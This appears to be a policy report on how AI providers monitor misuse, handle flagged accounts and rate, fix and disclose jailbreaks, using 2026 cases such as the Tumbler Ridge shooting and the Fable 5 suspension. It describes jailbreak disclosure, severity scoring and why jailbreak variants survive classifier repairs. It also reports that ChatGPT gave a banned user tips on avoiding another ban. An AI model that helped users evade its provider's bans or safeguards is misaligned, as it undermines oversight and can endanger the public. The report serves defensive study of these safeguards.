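OpenAI carries some information from one ChatGPT conversation to the next for a different purpose, to help the model respond safely. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes, kept for a limited time, about earlier signs of serious danger. If a user talks about hurting a classmate on Monday and asks an ordinary-looking question about the school's layout on Thursday, the note can make the model more careful.

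In OpenAI's tests, the updates that included these notes increased safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others that developed over several conversations. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 10% to about 15% or from 60% to about 91%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors. OpenAI uses the notes only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though it may try similar methods for biology and hacking.

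### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Hostile accounts are rare, so even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people. Suppose one account in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector is 99% accurate, meaning that it flags 99% of hostile accounts and clears 99% of innocent ones. A provider with a million accounts would get these results:

| | Hostile accounts | Innocent accounts |
|---|---|---|
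| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
| Still flagged after a second, independent check of the same accuracy | 98 | 100 |

After the first check, only 99 of the 10,098 flagged accounts are hostile. A provider that banned all of them automatically would ban about 100 innocent customers for every attacker. Having staff review each account for ten minutes instead would take almost 1,700 hours. If the staff were also 99% accurate, about half the accounts they banned would still be innocent.

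Requiring more evidence before investigating an account can spare many ordinary users from investigation. In the earlier example of counting flags, a threshold of five would pick out 98 of the 100 attackers and about 3,400 ordinary users. Raising it to seven would pick out 88 attackers and only about 70 ordinary users. The provider would miss ten more attackers, but most of the accounts it investigated would be hostile.

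That calculation assumes that all innocent users behave alike, which they don't. Suppose 1,000 of the million accounts belong to honest security workers whose requests trigger the filter as often as an attacker's do. The seven-flag rule would pick out about 880 of them, and fewer than one in ten of all the accounts it picked out would be hostile. Counting more of the same flags wouldn't separate these workers from attackers. The provider needs either to know who the workers are, which is a reason to combine monitoring with trusted access, or to have a person look at what they are working on.

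### What reviewers can do

At OpenAI, trained staff review the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the account's past behavior. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or refer the case for deeper investigation if the user may be planning violence. Anthropic limits access more strictly for the business data it stores under its 30-day rule. By default, no employees can read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag.

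The provider then has to choose a response. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists warnings, limits on access and termination, and the choice depends partly on severity and repeat violations. A warning does little harm if the flag was wrong, but it alerts a real attacker. Limiting access, such as by making the model refuse more security questions, lets an innocent customer keep working while the provider gathers more evidence. For a serious offense, OpenAI aims to disable the account immediately and may ban the user's other accounts.

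Sometimes the provider should contact someone other than the person misusing the account. If a key was stolen, banning the account without explanation would punish the victim. Anthropic shares findings from its investigations with governments and other partners when it considers them relevant. OpenAI notifies police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, and in rare cases alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. OpenAI doesn't mention warning the threatened person in its description of this process, so that person's protection depends on the police receiving a referral and acting on it.

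### The price of a 30-day log

Many businesses pay for AI services under zero data retention (ZDR), in which the provider keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request. A provider can't monitor accounts over time if it immediately discards everything it would need to compare. Anthropic therefore stopped offering ZDR for Fable 5 when it introduced its 30-day storage rule with that model in June 2026, though customers could keep ZDR for older models. The rule changed nothing for consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

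Anthropic acknowledged in June that the rule carried "real costs" with customers, but argued that it needed the data to study and counter jailbreaks. Customers in regulated industries had the most trouble with the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes talks with more than 100 organizations in fields such as banking, health care and law. Many of these customers must limit who sees privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and they might not be allowed to show any of these to an Anthropic reviewer.

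Their contracts with their own customers were another obstacle. Suppose a law firm has promised 300 clients that no outside company will keep their documents. It can't use Fable 5 on those documents under the 30-day rule without breaking its promise or renegotiating with all of them. Even a firm that has made no such promise may have to notify every client when it adds a company that stores their data.

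Anthropic has since softened the rule. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications while the company prepares a permanent alternative. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. In November, the 30-day rule was still the default for every Fable and Mythos model, and the exception didn't include Mythos. Real-time classifiers still check the exempt traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the exception in response to misuse. For now, though, these customers have lost much of the protection against slow attacks that was Anthropic's stated reason for the rule.

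Thirty days may also be too short. Anthropic's 2025 standard for weapons assumed that a non-expert would need help over weeks or months. An attacker who sent one suspicious request a week would never have more than five in a 30-day log. Anthropic keeps flagged data longer, which helps only if at least one of those requests triggers a flag.

### Monitoring data that the provider can't read

Anthropic's permanent alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the log of conversations in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of these conversations for signs of hacking, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. The customer's staff receive and review the flags, with no human review by Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays its cloud company for the storage.

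OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its existing checks for ZDR customers evaluate each interaction separately, so they can't detect patterns across interactions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* explains that the new system keeps the content on the customer's infrastructure and sends OpenAI only limited safety signals. OpenAI is also developing a version that would store the content, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

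Both designs protect a bank's secrets much better than an ordinary log does, but they make false positives harder to correct. If OpenAI receives only a signal that an account may be developing malware, its staff can't read the code to see whether the account belongs to a criminal or a security team. OpenAI must then trust the signal, ask the customer or do nothing. Anthropic has the customer do the review, which works well when the culprit is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen key. It would work badly if the customer were hostile, because the attacker would receive the warning. Limiting the system to customers that Anthropic has approved reduces this risk, though a criminal could still take over an approved company.

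Separate storage may also hide attacks that involve several customers. An intruder who steals keys from five customers and sends a fifth of the work through each leaves only part of the evidence in each customer's log. The provider could still detect the attack if its systems compared signals across customers. Neither company's announcement explains how far its system will do this.

### What a ban achieves

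A ban does little to slow an attacker who can easily open another account. Suppose an attacker works for three days before the provider notices and bans them, then spends an hour setting up a new account. The attacker loses about 1% of their time. If the provider notices after two hours instead, the attacker loses a third. Faster detection and harder sign-up therefore matter more than the number of bans, which can rise because the same people keep coming back.

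Attackers can also switch to another company's models or carry on without AI. Zhipu turned to less protected models after Fable 5's safeguards frustrated it, without having been banned. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which suggests that much of the work was being done elsewhere. These are individual cases, and no provider can tell from its own records how many banned users move to a competitor. To measure this, providers would have to compare their lists of banned users, which would raise privacy problems and could lead all of them to ban someone whom one company had banned by mistake.

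Users banned by mistake need a way to reverse the ban, and the base-rate example shows that there could be many of them. OpenAI lets users appeal by email or through its support service. But its policy is only that it "may" notify users of the reasons for its decision, and someone who doesn't know why they were banned will struggle to argue against it. OpenAI's description of the process gives no figures for appeals. The share that succeed would help show how often reviewers make mistakes, though imperfectly, since some innocent users never appeal and some guilty ones do.

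### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A ban protects the provider's system but doesn't stop a person who is dangerous without access to it. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The victims were her mother, stepbrother, and an educational assistant and five students at her former school. OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for concerning behavior but hadn't told the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

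The monitoring had worked up to a point. Sixteen days after the shooting, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had then considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral, and OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

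British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, arguing that a warning could have prevented the deaths in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that the company's leaders didn't act. More than 30 survivors and victims' families have also sued. No court has yet decided these claims. Even if the staff did recommend a referral, the police might not have been able to prevent an attack eight months later.

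In September, a Mother Jones investigation found that ChatGPT gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). If so, the model helped her get around one of OpenAI's own safeguards, and providers should test for this as they test for other harmful answers.

OpenAI changed its referral rules in two main ways. Mental health and behavioral experts now help assess difficult cases, and a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider the risk imminent. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account to the police. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

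The letter says the work with experts took place "several months ago", so it began before the shooting. It doesn't mention whether OpenAI applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. A provider that lowers its threshold for calling the police should review its serious past cases, because the users involved may still be dangerous. To do that, it has to keep the relevant conversations after a ban.

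With a lower threshold, police also visit more innocent people. Suppose 10 of a provider's 100 million users are planning a killing, and its reviewers wrongly refer only one innocent user in a million. They would still refer 100 innocent people, at least ten for every planner they caught. Many people would accept that to save lives, but a police visit can be frightening or even dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. Users who fear a police visit may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and then it can't direct them to help.

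Outsiders can't yet judge whether OpenAI set the right threshold. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked for details of the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT. In September, the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce them, and OpenAI is challenging the order in court. The company's policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, allows it to disclose user data under valid legal process. The policy also allows, but doesn't require, disclosure when OpenAI believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

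Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced in the House of Commons in June, would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill wouldn't explicitly require chatbot companies to call the police, but they would have to report any criteria they use for doing so, and how often they do it, to a new Digital Safety Commission. According to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, the commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police.

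The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34's AI provisions* objects that unclear duties and large fines would push AI companies into acting as intermediaries between users and the police. A company that risks a fine for doing too little, but nothing for reporting too much, does have a reason to over-report. Clear guidance would reduce that pressure, but it may take a long time to arrive. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticizes the bill for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations and relying on a commission that doesn't exist yet. He quotes an opposition member of parliament who, citing the government's own estimates, said the commission and its first rules would take 12 to 18 months or more. A parliamentary committee planned to begin hearings on the bill in mid-November.

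The reporting requirement would help with over-reporting because it would reveal a sudden jump in police referrals. However, the published version of each company's report would have to omit the circumstances of those referrals, so only the commission could check whether they were justified.

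## Rating and fixing a reported jailbreak

Monitoring misses some jailbreaks, and a provider may learn about those only when an outsider reports them. The provider then has to confirm that the jailbreak works, judge how dangerous it is, fix it, test the fix, and agree with the finder on what each of them may publish. Software companies have handled reports of ordinary security flaws in much this way for decades, but few AI companies do the same for jailbreaks.

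### Where to send a report

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 AI companies. They found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programs they have. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

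The rules also differ between programs, even within one company.

| Program | Who can submit | Payment | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Nothing about a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Yes | Nothing, because a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covers all prompts, answers and findings |
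| Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The findings, once the finder and Anthropic have agreed on timing |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biology because of outside pressure, since it started the cyber program after the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic may also be less open about biology because a detailed answer about a biological weapon is dangerous to publish. That danger would justify keeping the answer secret, but not the existence of a jailbreak.

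They also write that researchers outside the bounty programs have no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page partly addresses this with a form for reporting universal jailbreaks in biology.

A bounty has to compete with what a jailbreak would sell for elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic's top reward was $26,000, and the company calculated that a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000, or $700 an hour on the same assumption. But only winners earn that much. In the company's public challenge on chemical weapons questions, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and only four answered all eight. At that success rate, a $35,000 prize would be worth an average of about $410 to each of the 339. Anthropic's contractors therefore also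 watch black markets for jailbreaks, and the company has said it may raise its rewards if jailbreaks sell for more there.

### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher looking for jailbreaks usually has to violate the provider's usage policy, which prohibits requests for harmful answers. Software companies often deal with this through a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow set rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because ordinary security programs often exclude them. Anthropic, for example, welcomes good-faith research into weaknesses in its systems under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, but directs jailbreak reports to its other programs.

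Researchers could also lose their accounts, because testing a biology filter looks the same to a provider's monitoring systems as trying to make a weapon. Anthropic solves this for accepted bounty participants by giving them free access to a separate version of the model for authorized testing. A safe harbor for everyone else would need to cover account bans as well as lawsuits.

Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the same legal risk gives companies a reason to leave reports unanswered. They offer no direct evidence that any company has done so, and reports would also go unanswered if a safety team were understaffed.

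The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, published with the NCSC in September 2025, explored how far software disclosure practice can help with AI safeguards. According to Professional Security, the two bodies started from the NCSC's toolkit for handling vulnerability reports and suggested principles for bounty programs, which pay for reports, and disclosure programs, which accept them. They also drew on the institute's experience judging a public red-teaming contest.

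They saw such programs as a useful way to keep safeguards working after a model's release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But sorting the reports takes staff time, and a company without good basic security may mishandle what it receives. A provider that opens a public form before it has anyone to read the submissions may leave more reports unanswered.

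### Reproducing the jailbreak

Engineers can usually reproduce a software flaw by following the same steps, but a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If a jailbreak works on 20% of attempts, a reviewer who tries it five times has about a one in three chance of seeing it fail every time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and might reject a valid report. With 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 1%.

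Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore recommends that reports of harmful answers state how often those answers appear. Its standard form also has fields for the system involved, timestamps, steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies it violates. Timestamps matter because the provider may have changed its classifiers since the test. They can also help the provider find the original exchange in its logs, which could settle disputes such as whether Fable 5 produced all the answers that Pliny the Liberator published.

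A reviewer also has to find out what else the technique works on. The finder may have tried it on only three easy tasks, and how dangerous it is depends on whether it also works on hard ones.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Anthropic wants developers and governments to discuss a jailbreak's severity in the same terms. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

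The reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can already do the same | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different tasks does it work on? | A single software flaw | Many targets or types of attack |
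| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder who keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the reviewer adds the four scores, and the total determines the initial level. The reviewer may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic lists three reasons for raising it: the jailbreak produced something very dangerous, nobody can fix it soon, or it becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

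Unreliable results reduce the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed software flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick them out.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switched off safety behavior across many offensive tasks would be CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials would be CJS-0.

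Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the date affects a rating. Suppose a jailbreak leads a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could. The capability gain is large, so the reviewer scores the other axes. If the technique finds only this flaw, it scores 0 for breadth, and if a trusted finder keeps the technique secret, it also scores 0 for discoverability. The total could then be modest even though the jailbreak exposed one of the most serious flaws in years. The reviewer could still raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

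Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the same jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating is the same even if the technique is public and works on the first try, because the reviewer doesn't score the other axes.

A rating can therefore become too high when a competitor releases a model with the same ability, or too low when someone leaks a secret technique. The rule against lowering a level restricts the reviewer's discretion within one assessment, so it need not prevent a lower rating when the baseline changes. A provider should rate its unfixed jailbreaks again after either event.

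Anthropic still described the scale as an "early draft" in December 2026.

### Where the scale could mislead

Adding the scores lets a low score on one axis cancel out a high score on another. Suppose one jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, and another scores 1, 1, 1 and 2 on the same axes. Both total 5, but the first gives attackers much more capability and is less dangerous only while it stays secret. A provider should therefore publish or share the four scores along with the level.

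The zero-gain rule can also underrate a jailbreak if the reviewer tests too few tasks. In Anthropic's tests, other models could do everything that Fable 5 had done in the June Amazon report, so the capability gain would be zero and that jailbreak would be CJS-0. But the same technique might unlock harder tasks that the other models can't do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos models, but describes no tests on harder tasks.

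Several low-rated jailbreaks can sometimes add up to a serious one. If each CJS level is four times as serious as the one below, a CJS-3 jailbreak is as serious as 16 separate CJS-1 jailbreaks. But adding up severity this way can overstate or understate the combined risk. Sixteen ways of getting the same harmless-looking scan give an attacker little more than one does, while five narrow jailbreaks that each unlock a different stage of a break-in might let the attacker complete the whole attack.

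Anthropic's rule on linked jailbreaks covers the second case, but only if somebody notices the link. The link is hard to notice when five people report months apart, or when one of the five jailbreaks works on another company's model. The zero-gain rule makes it even harder, because existing tools might already be able to do each stage. Each report would then be rated CJS-0, even if no existing tool could carry out all five stages without supervision. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign was dangerous largely because its software let Claude do successive stages of an attack. Reviewers should therefore keep a list of the attack stages that unfixed jailbreaks cover, including jailbreaks rated CJS-0.

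Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has given software flaws scores from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS provided a common language but turned out to be a poor guide to what to fix first, partly because its scores don't reflect whether criminals are using a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal agencies on CVSS scores.

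None of the four CJS axes measures whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, either, but Anthropic considers this when deciding how to respond. It promises to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems.

Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale leaves out what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous on a model that can change a company's live servers than on a customer service chatbot. A provider often can't know what its customers have connected the model to, so each customer would have to adjust the rating for its own system. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

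### Who should do the scoring

Providers currently grade the jailbreaks of their own models, and they benefit from low grades. A universal jailbreak embarrasses a company that advertises how well its model withstood testing, and a high grade may also entitle the finder to a larger payment. Anthropic's biology bounty uses an internal rubric and leaves the decision to the company's "sole criteria and discretion".

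But the provider is also best placed to score a jailbreak quickly. It has the logs, and it has a version of the model without safeguards, which is needed to measure how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserves. Sending every report to an outside body first could add days to a repair that might take hours.

A sensible compromise would let the provider give the first rating and start the repair, then have an independent expert check the rating. The expert would need to check low ratings as well as high ones, because the main danger is that a provider rates a serious jailbreak too low. If a provider rated 200 reports as low in a year, an expert could check 20 chosen at random. Finding four serious ones would suggest that about 40 of the 200 were serious.

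Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that providers publish their rubrics and let finders appeal to an independent expert. Senior management would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the provider would include these decisions in its published statistics. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also support the CJS scale because they think the industry needs a standard way to assess jailbreaks, but CJS covers only hacking, so they want similar scales for other dangerous subjects.

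*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would give more of the work to the US government. It proposes that the government's AI testing center, CAISI, and the National Security Agency should receive new jailbreak reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and rate their severity. This would remove the provider's conflict of interest and reveal attacks that transfer between models. But governments have their own interests, and a researcher abroad may not want to send a working cyberattack tool to an American intelligence agency.

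### Rival scales

CNAS published a proposed scale a few days before Anthropic did. It rates a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the answers are and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. It also rates depth, which is whether the jailbreak gets one answer or lasts through a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. CJS has no direct equivalent of depth.

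Depth would have helped describe the UK AI Security Institute's results on Fable 5. According to CNAS, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to tasks where the model acts over several steps. A reviewer using CJS would have to reflect that progress in the scores for breadth or capability gain.

The bounty company 0DIN rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* bases this score on how many companies and models a technique affects, how reusable it is and how good the answers it produces are. This helps a company that buys jailbreaks compare them across the industry. But a technique that affected only the most dangerous model could score lower than one that affected ten weak models.

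The security organization OWASP is developing a broader system, AIVSS, that also covers problems such as poisoned training data. Resilient Cyber considers OWASP well suited to host a common jailbreak scale, because companies would not control the scale used to rate their own products. Its author discloses that he is a founding member of AIVSS. He also warns that if every company and regulator keeps its own scale, users will have to translate between them.

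### Repairing a jailbreak in hours or days

In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic expected to fix many jailbreaks in 1 to 10 days by adjusting a classifier. An attack that revealed a fundamental weakness might need a new kind of defense, which would take weeks or months. The choice of repair would depend on how good the jailbreak was, whether it was public, what the repair would cost and how much it would disrupt honest users.

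For the faster repair, Anthropic has a language model write many variations of the reported jailbreak and adds them to the classifier's training data. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, divided into an older and a newer half. Training the classifier on variations of the older attacks reduced the share of newer attacks that succeeded from 11% to 0.53%.

Dividing the data by date made this a fairer test than training and testing on the same attacks. However, all the prompts came from one red-teaming program, and some participants may have used the same methods throughout. The result is good evidence that the repair works on later versions of familiar attacks, but weaker evidence that it works on new kinds of attack.

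Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. It also blocked more harmless requests. On a set of difficult biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. These questions are much closer to the forbidden subject than ordinary traffic, so most users would have seen a smaller increase. Anthropic thought it could reduce the problem by adding more harmless biology to the training data.

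### A trial of what a jailbreak gives an attacker

Anthropic also measured the uplift from a jailbreak that an expert red-teamer had recently developed. It recruited 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

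The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak greatly reduced the quality of the model's help.

This supports the idea that someone can get past a filter and still gain little. But with eight people per group, a trial can reliably detect only very large differences, of around 1.5 standard deviations, where the average person in one group beats about 93% of the other. The jailbreak could have given a moderate advantage that the trial missed, and the technical problems may have held back the group using it. Anthropic also warned against assuming that the result applies to other jailbreaks.

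A trial like this measures capability gain directly, whereas a reviewer using a scale has to estimate it. But the trial takes days and two dozen volunteers, so a provider can't run one before every repair. It would make more sense to fix a serious jailbreak first, then run the trial on a private copy of the old system to check whether the rating was right.

### The June 2026 classifier

Anthropic finished fixing the jailbreak in the Amazon report within three weeks of Fable 5's release. The US government had restricted access to the model over the report. Working with the government, Anthropic had trained a classifier by June 30 that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the model might still provide some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

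Anthropic estimated in 2025 that training a classifier takes less than an hour, so most of the repair time probably went on reviewing the evidence, testing and agreeing with the government on what to block. A provider may speed up repairs more by settling those questions in advance than by training faster. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

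The repair made Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase, so outsiders can't tell whether the repair was worthwhile. If the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, as Anthropic maintains, the repair interrupted honest programmers more often and added very little security. It is easier to justify if the technique might have worked on harder tasks, or if the model would otherwise have stayed unavailable. Providers can reduce such false alarms later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier in August.

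CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but that claim isn't in Anthropic's announcement.

### Why variants can survive a repair

A classifier learns from examples where to draw the line between harmful and harmless requests. Training it on a reported jailbreak shifts the line near that jailbreak and similar ones. CNAS explains that the line is always an approximation, so the classifier still labels some harmful requests as harmless.

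If a provider trains a classifier on 1,000 variations of a reported jailbreak that all share an unusual phrase, the classifier may learn to block the phrase and miss the same attack without it. Generated variations help only if they differ in the ways that real attackers will think of. The provider could instead block anything remotely similar to the jailbreak, but it would then block many more honest users.

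Resilient Cyber describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible hostile prompt. The difficulty is blocking every harmful phrasing while still allowing the harmless ones. Resilient Cyber explains the result by saying that finite rules can't cover infinitely many phrasings, but a single rule that blocked every message would cover them all. The proof doesn't predict how long an attacker will take to find the next variant.

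The figure of over 99% therefore applies only to the technique in the Amazon report. To learn whether a repair works more generally, a provider should ask people who haven't seen the training examples to attack the new classifier, starting from the reported jailbreak. If they take 40 hours to find a working variant when the original took two, the repair has made the jailbreak much harder. If they find one in 20 minutes, it has mostly blocked a particular wording. The provider should also run the new classifier on a sample of harmless requests from the users it is most likely to affect, such as programmers in the June case.

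### What to publish and when

In ordinary software security, people who find a flaw usually keep it secret for a few months while the company fixes it, then publish it. Anthropic follows this custom for flaws in its own software, and tells researchers in its bounty program for such flaws that it fully supports their right to disclose them publicly.

There are good reasons to keep some details of a jailbreak secret for longer. Variants may still work after the fix, and the original may work on other companies' models. People who downloaded open-weight models may never install a fix. Publishing the exact prompt could therefore help attackers long after the first provider has blocked it.

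A permanent NDA goes much further than these reasons require. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from three companies and reports it through one company's bounty program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that such agreements don't clearly allow the researcher to tell the other two, so their customers may stay exposed. They propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers tell governments and any other affected company.

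Anthropic's cyber program already comes close to this, since participants can report the same jailbreak to other companies and publish after agreeing on the timing. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released in July 2026, sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. That organization has coordinated software fixes between companies since 1988. Providers don't have to respond, and reporting a jailbreak doesn't guarantee a fix. The jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was already public when DeepSeek released the model.

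## Deciding when to withdraw or hold back a model

A provider usually fixes a jailbreak while customers keep using the model. If that looks too dangerous, it can withdraw the model until the fix is ready. It can also delay releasing a new model whose safeguards seem too weak. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to hold models back.

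### The June 2026 suspension

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government testing of advanced models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11, evening | Amazon tells officials about its researchers' bypass |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
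| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The department lets selected partners use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns to the public |

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the launch and that officials had not objected. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

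Amazon shared its findings with Anthropic before contacting the government. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon was putting its own $13 billion investment in Anthropic at risk. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns more about advanced models in general than about Anthropic.

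The department's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times (2026) reported, based on a copy seen by Bloomberg. The requirement covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users but kept its other models available.

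Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for these partners, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Fable 5 could not return until the retrained classifier was ready.

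Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, reporting significant jailbreaks, and sharing its threat reports before publishing them. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the letter that lifted the controls lets the department reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

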